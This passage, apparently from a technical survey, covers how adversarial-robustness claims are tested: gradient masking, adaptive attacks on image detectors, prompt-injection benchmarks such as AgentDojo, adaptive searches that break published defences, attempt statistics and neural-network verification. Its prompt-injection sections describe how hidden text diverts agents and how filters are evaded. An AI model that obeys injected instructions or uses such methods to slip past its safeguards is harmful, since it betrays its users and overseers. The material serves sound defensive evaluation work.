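Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks stayed within the budgets set in the original papers. They defeated six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the one from Mądry and colleagues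 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That defence has kept its reputation, and RobustBench lists a model trained with it at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

The same fault still appears in newer defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined systems that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, which is meant to remove any adversarial change. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that followed its true gradients but failed against black-box attacks and against BPDA with an imitating network. Another, designed to produce more realistic reconstructions, stayed robust under all of these. The attack that followed its true gradients was the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if those gradients were not obscured. At the large budget of 16/255, however, BPDA with the imitating network was sometimes stronger.

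AutoAttack also misses weaknesses. RobustBench records the best result of any known attack next to AutoAttack's, and the two differ for several models:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Accuracy under best known attack (%) | What the better attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked model | 75.28 | 73.10 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, added to another robust model | 72.08 | 68.94 | APGD with BPDA |
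| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | AutoAttack plus transfer from the model it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 | One APGD restart and 30 Square Attack restarts |

MeanSparse is a component that developers add to a model after training. In tests with AutoAttack, adding it to the top-ranked model raised robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, which would have put the modified model first in the ranking. The same change lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points under the better attack.

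### Checking the attack

Some combinations of results are impossible if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several that testers can look for, and the first row below follows from the same logic.

| What the tester varies | What should happen | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or restarts | The attack gets no weaker | It returns its last point instead of its best one |
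| Larger budget | Accuracy falls | The search is stuck |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy reaches 0% | The gradients, loss or code are faulty |
| One large step or many small ones | Many small steps do at least as well | The search is stuck at a local maximum |
| Black-box or white-box attack | The white-box attack does at least as well | The model masks its gradients |
| 100,000 random points within the budget | They reveal no error that the gradient attack missed | The gradients are misleading |

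An attacker with an unlimited budget can change every pixel by any amount, and so can replace a picture of a cat with one of a lorry. Any accuracy that remains therefore means that the attack's search failed, unless the model gives the same answer to every input. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack that could change each pixel across the full range left one small network with 16% accuracy. The researchers attributed this to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss and went on to refine APGD instead.

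This check also finds bugs in attack software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran attacks with no limit on the size of the change. One library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images under the Euclidean norm, while several other attacks reached 100% on the same models. A developer who had used only the faulty version might have mistaken its failures for robustness in the model.

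Parts of this work can run automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, screens a model before the main attacks. One of its checks applies a threshold of 0.15 to the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. Passing such checks is still weak evidence. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of checks may not cover every case of masking, and an attack can pass every check while targeting the wrong part of the defence.

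### Building an attack for a particular defence

By 2020, researchers who proposed defences knew they were supposed to try adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had attempted this. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. Testing defences for language models also requires fitted attacks, in which the attacker searches over text.

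Detectors are a good example of what fitting an attack to a defense involves. The developer adds a second component rather than making the classifier itself more robust. This component computes a suspicion score *D*(*x*) for each input *x* and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The attacker then needs a single input that the classifier gets wrong and that doesn't trigger the alarm. An attack that ignores the detector may trigger the alarm every time, even if it always fools the classifier.

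Testers can put both conditions into a single quantity. Let *m*(*x′*) be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which is negative when the classifier errs. The attack then searches within the budget for an *x′* that minimises

max( *m*(*x′*), λ · (*D*(*x′*) − τ) ).

If this value is negative, both conditions hold. The positive number λ puts the two scores on a similar scale so neither dominates the search. At each step, the attack works on whichever condition is further from being met.

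In the linear model example, the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5 serves as *m*, since the attacker wants it negative. A detector added to the model raises an alarm whenever *x*₂ exceeds 0.5. The earlier attack ended at (0.48, 0.52), where the model errs but the detector catches the input. With λ = 1, the two quantities there are −0.06 and 0.02. The second is larger, so the adaptive attack lowers *x*₂ by a step of 0.04. At the new point, (0.48, 0.48), both quantities are −0.02, so the model still errs but the detector raises no alarm. The input is also still within the budget of 0.12. Someone testing with only the first attack would have concluded that the detector stops the evasion.

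Testing real detectors takes more work. If the detector returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", the tester has to find its internal score or train a smooth imitation of the detector to supply gradients. If the detector is random, the tester averages over its randomness. The search can use approximations, but the tester has to run the final inputs through the real, unmodified system and count only those that evade it as successes. The threshold must also be the one the developer will deploy. A detector that raises an alarm on everything stops every attack, so a robustness figure means little without the rate of false alarms on ordinary inputs.

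Detectors have a poor record under such tests. Carlini and Wagner showed in early work that adaptive attackers could evade all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

Florian Tramèr proved in 2021 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, in the following sense. Suppose a classifier with a detector classifies the unaltered input *x* correctly without raising an alarm, and for every change to *x* of up to ε it either answers correctly or raises an alarm. Then one can construct a classifier without a detector that answers correctly for every change of up to ε/2.

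Given an altered input *x̂*, the construction searches all inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that raises no alarm, and returns the label that the original system gives it. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered *x* is within ε/2 of *x̂* and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from *x*, so its label must be correct. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that works up to ε.

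Developers can judge whether a detector's results are plausible by checking what they imply about classifiers. Suppose someone reports that a detector for CIFAR-10 protects 90% of images against ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255. If so, a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best known model reaches 73.71%. The reported result is more likely to come from an incomplete attack on the detector than from such a large advance.

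The argument has limits, though. The construction searches every input within ε/2, which nobody could do for real images. The theorem therefore shows that a robust classifier exists without providing one that anybody could run, and a usable detector might exist where no usable classifier does. The classifier is also robust at only half the detector's distance, so a detector that succeeds at 8/255 implies a classifier only at 4/255. Finally, the theorem covers only detectors that withstand every change within a given distance, not those that merely make attacks harder for someone with limited queries.

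### Comparing results

In their NIST classification, Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on attacks and defences are rarely comparable. Papers may use different budgets, test images, attacks or amounts of computing power. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, used three attacks on a fixed quarter of the test images to save computing time, and its figures were about 0.5% higher than those in RobustBench. This difference is harmless if the reader knows about it, but it exceeds the gap between many neighbouring places in the RobustBench ranking.

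Even two tests that name the same attack may differ. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. Each could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For every image, the researchers recorded the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. They then scored each attack by how close it came to these best results across all budgets:

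optimality = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*\*).

Here *A* is the area under the model's curve of robust accuracy against budget, measured with the attack being scored. *A*\* is the same area with the best results combined, and *B* is the area if no attack succeeded. If *B* is 0.09, *A* is 0.05 and *A*\* is 0.03, the attack scores 0.04/0.06, or 67%.

For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The original ran once by default. ART's version restarted five times, so it used up its passes before it had explored small changes. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, however, the original scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's used DLR. A report that names only "APGD" leaves out the settings that caused these differences. No single attack scored 100%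 on average, which supports combining several.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of attacks for a given amount of computing. Starting with no attacks, their method repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack yields the largest improvement per pass. They built their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The largest ensemble used 12,000 passes per image. At AutoAttack's own budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for ℓ2 changes, on 10 for ℓ1 and on only 5 for ℓ∞. One ImageNet model's accuracy under ℓ2 changes was 15.5% against the ensemble, compared with 20.3% against AutoAttack. For ℓ∞, the most common test, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 percentage points on average, so the new ensembles are a useful addition for the other norms but do not replace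 AutoAttack for ℓ∞. All their attacks follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that the attacks do not give faithful results for defences that obscure gradients.

Their curves also show how much a model's rank depends on the chosen budget. When they reran AutoAttack with different ℓ2 budgets, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. A developer who expects an attacker to make larger changes than the benchmark allows may therefore pick the wrong model from its ranking.

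Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce computation when comparing a new model with an established one. The developer first attacks the new model with a small ensemble. If the new model's curve is already below the curve that the full ensemble gave for the established model, the developer can reject the new model early, because further attacks can only lower its curve. A stronger attack on the established model could still reverse the ranking, though.

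## Testing language models against hostile text

PGD changes pixel values by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "send" to "delete". An attacker can compute a gradient on the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but must then round the result to real tokens, which may undo the gain. GCG, a well-known attack of this type, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes such attacks as still unreliable and generally recommends searching over the text directly.

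Text also lacks a useful norm for measuring how much an attacker has changed an input. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. An attacker who writes a web page for a model to read has no original text to compare it with. The attack budget therefore has to specify where the attacker can place text, how long it can be and how many attempts the attacker gets.

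An attack's success is also harder to judge with a chatbot than with a classifier. A tester can compare a classifier's answer with the correct label, but a person or another model has to decide whether a chatbot's reply gives real help with a crime.

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of legitimate ones. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail. Indirect injection is especially dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. The victim may never see the hostile text, and an attacker can use one page to target every agent that reads it.

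### AgentDojo and fixed lists of attacks

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a popular benchmark for indirect injection. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack, and combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. Typically, the user asks the agent to do something like summarise unread e-mails and forward the summary to a colleague, while the attacker wants it to do something else, such as send calendar entries to an outside server. The benchmark puts the hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an e-mail, and runs the agent. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see which of the two tasks the agent carried out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model as judge. The benchmark also gives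 the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can achieve it.

Such a test measures attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate here is the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

The hostile text comes from fixed templates, which *AgentDojo* describes as relatively simple. Training a model on these or similar templates may teach it to recognise their wording but not to ignore other instructions in the same place. A low attack success rate can also be unrelated to the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would have looked nearly perfect.

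*AutoDojo* generates new injections, which succeeded at a substantial rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack. Against some weak defences they did worse than the fixed injections, because the benchmark requires them to differ from all the originals. The sensible way to combine fixed and generated injections is AutoAttack's rule, which counts a case as safe only if every attack on it failed.

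*PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that did best against AgentDojo's own attacks on a small model let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

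- prompting, which adds instructions or marks which text the model should trust;
- training on known attacks;
- filters, which are separate models that scan inputs or outputs for attacks;
- secret knowledge, which runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence. Most of the attacks were automated searches that used the system's responses to improve the next attempt. For defences tested on AgentDojo, the search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 cases, and a case counted as broken if any query succeeded. The table gives results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a fine-tuned model.

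| Defence | Kind | Utility (%) | Cases broken by the fixed attack (%) | Cases broken by the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 75 | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 73 | 21 | 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 73 | 5 | 96 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72 | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59 | 28 | 90 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39 | 15 | 90 |
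| PIGuard | Filter | 39 | 0 | 71 |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 58 | 0 | 89 |

The remaining four did no better on other benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which were both trained on known attacks. Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret key, is meant to detect text that diverts the model to a different task, but the attacker still got the model to do the other task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

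Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because the fixed attack used one template, while the search had up to 800 tries. But in the cases it broke, the search needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. Information about the defence also helped. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search broke 76% of cases against MELON without details of how MELON worked and 95% with them.

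PIGuard held up best in the table, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74% without it. Some of its protection may therefore come from blocking useful work, as with image detectors that raise too many false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The evidence supports using skilled people alongside automated attacks, but it doesn't show that a typical human tester is better than the search. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how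 the defence works, which they did not do in their competition.

They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hostile text that arrives later can't change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. But such an agent is less useful because it can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking these designs with full knowledge of their rules, and treats how well they resist a strong adaptive attacker as an open question.

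Some defenders have responded by narrowing their claims. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method, limits its robustness claims to attacks written without reference to the defended model. Its developers also tried an adaptive search, but for most combinations of model and defence the search never received any reward to learn from, and they declined to report this as robustness.

### Repeated attempts

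If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. From the same test, a developer may therefore report that a model resists 98% of attacks, and a critic may say that a persistent attacker will probably get through.

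Repeated attacks on a model are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security company Gray Swan found that attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The likely reason for the difference is that some targets are much easier than others, so additional attempts mostly succeed against the same targets again.

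Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. These successes, about 15 in total, were all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. All 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen scenarios failed. The overall rate doesn't match the rate in the broken scenario or in the others, so a report should give the share of scenarios broken as well as the share of attempts that succeeded.

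### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. In general, the bound after *n* attempts with no successes is about 3/*n*.

If an attack fails 300 times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is at most about 1%. At a 1% success rate, however, the attack has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that 100 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the tester would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

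The bound also covers only attacks like those in the sample. In the table above, the fixed attack never succeeded against MELON. With 80 cases, that gives an upper bound of about 4% on that attack's success rate, but the search succeeded in 89% of cases.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. No attack succeeded when its strongest safeguards were on. If the scenarios are representative, this result gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt, but repeated attempts on one scenario provide less information than attempts on different scenarios. Without the extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended thinking.

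*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, this result would put the leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the attacker developed new attempts from earlier ones, so the 15,000 attacks may amount to far fewer independent tests.

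### Developers' figures in 2026

Developers now report attackers' success rates by number of attempts, but their figures are hard to compare. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, Anthropic reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later round. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, was 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's. This difference between the tests is as large as many differences between models, so the figures for Opus 5 and Astra don't establish how much those two models differ in robustness.

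These are also fixed lists, although people wrote the attacks against recent models. Both companies have retired older benchmarks because their models had reached nearly perfect scores. OpenAI generates half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks with an attacker model that it kept out of training, which helps to show whether the defence works against attacks that were not used to train it.

Anthropic also uses attackers that refine their attempts, and argues that this is harsher than reality because most real attackers can't practise on the target and risk detection with each attempt. Its coding test is less strict in one respect, because the attacker trained on earlier models and then transferred its attacks to Opus 5. Such transfer usually weakens attacks on image classifiers. The attacker still broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts, or 4 of 40 with an added detector.

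Resistance to prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model, so a single figure can't describe two products that use the same model in different settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while attackers working through a graphical interface without safeguards had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt.

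### Errors in judging success

All these calculations assume that the tester can tell when an attack has worked. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the measured attack success rate is 2%. If the judge misses one success in five but raises no false alarms, the true rate is 2.5%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 92%, not the 87% implied by the measured rate. If the judge catches every success but counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the true rate is about 1% and the chance falls to 64%. Small errors matter most for models that resist most attacks. With a true rate of 0.1% and the same 1% false-alarm rate, nearly all the reported successes would be false alarms.

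If a judge reports no successes in 300 attempts, the only errors it can have made are missed successes. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1% if the judge detects every success, 1.25% if it detects 80% of them, and 2% if it detects half. If it never detects some type of success, the test provides no bound for that type.

Automated attacks make the problem worse because they search for whatever the judge scores highly. In the tests on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker learn to get high scores without achieving the real goal, so they checked by hand every attack the judge had marked successful. Checking by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find successes that the judge missed.

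Program checks like AgentDojo's are more dependable than a language model's judgment, but they sometimes fail, and human judges had to rule on disputed results in the competition. The number of successful attacks can also depend on how success is defined. In the competition's AgentDojo scoring, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, whereas the main results of Nasr and colleagues count the attacker's task alone. If an agent sends the stolen data and then abandons the user's request, the attack fails under the first rule but succeeds under the second.

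To estimate *s* and *f*, testers can have people label a random sample of the transcripts, including those the judge marked as failures. When successes are rare, the sample may contain none. Testers then need to give the judge transcripts of attacks known to have worked and count how many it marks as successes.

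## Proving that no small input change alters a prediction

Even if every attack tried on a model fails, a stronger one might succeed. A developer can rule this out with a proof if the model and the permitted input changes are small enough. The verifier (the program that looks for the proof) calculates limits on the model's output across all permitted inputs at once.

To prove that a classifier will keep predicting "cat", the verifier shows that the cat score minus each other class's score stays positive for every input within the budget. With ten classes, this takes nine proofs, one for each score difference.

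### Interval bounds

A typical network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. To find the lowest possible result of a linear layer, it uses the lower limit of each input that has a positive weight and the upper limit of each input that has a negative weight. A ReLU turns the range from −1 to 2 into the range from 0 to 2.

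Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two hidden values *h*₁ = *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*), and the output

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5.

The hidden values are always equal, so *y* is always 0.5. Interval bounds give a range of 0 to 1 for each hidden value. The lowest output they allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The proof that *y* is positive therefore fails, although the statement is true, because interval bounds treat *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent.

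Splitting the input range into quarters makes the proof succeed. If *x* is between 0.25 and 0.5, so are both hidden values, and *y* is at least 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.25. The other three quarters give the same lower bound, so *y* is positive everywhere. Splitting the range into halves would not have been enough, because it gives a lower bound of 0.

Interval bounds are sound, meaning that anything they prove is true (leaving aside rounding errors). They are also incomplete, meaning that a proof can fail even when no attack exists. One pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But splitting the input works only for networks with few inputs, because cutting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into four parts would produce 4³⁰⁷² pieces.

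### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation bounds each hidden value by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connections between hidden values. When *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) = *x*, so the verifier gets *y* = *x* − *x* + 0.5 = 0.5 without splitting.

The calculation is harder when the verifier doesn't know whether a ReLU's input is positive. Let *x* range from −1 to 1 instead. The ReLU now has a bend in the middle, but it stays between two straight lines:

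α*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1.

To bound *y* from below, the verifier uses the lower line for *h*₁ and the upper line for *h*₂:

*y* ≥ α*x* − (*x* + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)*x*.

With α = 0 or α = 1, this can be as low as −0.5, which is no better than interval bounds. With α = 0.5, it is 0 for every *x*, which is the best bound any slope gives here but is still below the true bound of 0.5. Modern verifiers adjust thousands of slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible.

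### Branch-and-bound, exact solvers and hard cases

The remaining gap comes from the bend in the ReLU, so the verifier can treat its two sides as separate cases. If *x* is at most 0, both hidden values are 0 and *y* = 0.5. If *x* is at least 0, both hidden values equal *x* and *y* is again 0.5. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier calculates a bound and, if it is too low, picks an uncertain ReLU and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases. It drops the cases it can prove and splits the rest again. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there, and linear programming finds the exact minimum. Given enough time, the search therefore ends with a proof or a counterexample, which makes it complete. Other exact solvers use mixed-integer programming, which gives each uncertain ReLU a variable that must be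 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

With *n* uncertain ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early, but no known method is fast for every network. As Mangal and colleagues note in their defence of certification, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly, when one exists, would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems for which none is known.

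Writing a logic puzzle as a network shows why verification is hard. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* must each be 0 or 1, and one rule of the puzzle is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The rule fails only when *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so adding up one such ReLU per rule counts the broken rules. ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so adding up one such expression per variable detects inputs with values between 0 and 1. An input that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that always quickly found such an input, or proved there was none, would therefore solve all puzzles of this kind quickly.

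This doesn't make every network hard to verify. One test described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all 100, with about 100 seconds allowed per puzzle.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams for the previous year.

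The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. Without that set, it solved 91%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Task | Network parameters | Input values | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
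|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | About 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 18 |

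A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. VGG-16 is more than a thousand times larger than the transformers, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformer problems allow every pixel value to change by 1/255, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformers' designers had also reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

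The people who propose problems select them for difficulty, so these shares are not certified accuracies. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could prove safe and those on which a PGD attack could succeed. Some problems also allow only very small changes. In one set of 100 problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these and refuted 6.

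Small networks have become much faster to verify. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves most of these problems in under three seconds, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows MATLAB users how to run it on them. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

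### Training models that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight. In certified training, the loss uses the worst scores that the bounds allow: the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the others. The network can reduce this loss only if the bounds themselves show that it is robust. Relying on interval bounds alone tends to cost a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix this loss with the loss under an ordinary attack:

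loss = (1 − κ) × attack loss + κ × interval loss,

where κ sets the balance. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method of this kind for VNN-COMP. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) | Undecided (%) |
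|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy on these images could be from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wide network's from 60.3% to 74.6%, depending on the undecided images. The low end of the standard network's range is almost six points higher, but the wide network may be the more robust of the two and only harder to verify. The wide network's 1,433 undecided images alone took almost 17 days of computing.

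At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the proofs are nearly exact. The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%, so a better verifier could raise the proven figure by at most 1.3 percentage points, and any further improvement has to come from the network itself. The best model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at this budget, about twice as much, but has no useful proven lower bound. Developers currently have to choose between a model that performs well under attack but has no proof, and one with a proof that misclassifies 43% of ordinary images.

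Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is useful mainly when combined with certified training, and they favour training based on Lipschitz bounds. If a score has a Lipschitz bound *K*, moving the input by a distance *d* changes the score by at most *K* × *d*. If the correct class leads by a margin *m*, and *K* applies to that margin, no change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the answer. For the linear model used earlier, *K* is √5, so the input (0.6, 0.4), which scores 0.3, is safe from changes smaller than 0.134 in Euclidean distance. The smallest successful attack begins at the same distance. Once *K* is known, the check takes almost no time.

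They also show that accuracy, robustness and easy certification need not conflict in theory. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some function with a suitable Lipschitz bound classifies all of them correctly and robustly. The argument does not guarantee that training will find this function, and the accuracies in the table suggest that current certified training is far from finding it.

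### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works without examining the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its usual form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

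A small change to the image moves the centre of the noise only slightly, so most of the noisy copies that the classifier could see before the change are about as likely afterwards. This limits how many votes can switch. Let *p* be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and suppose the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance *d*. The votes fall most if the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's move. In that worst case the winning share drops to

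Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ ),

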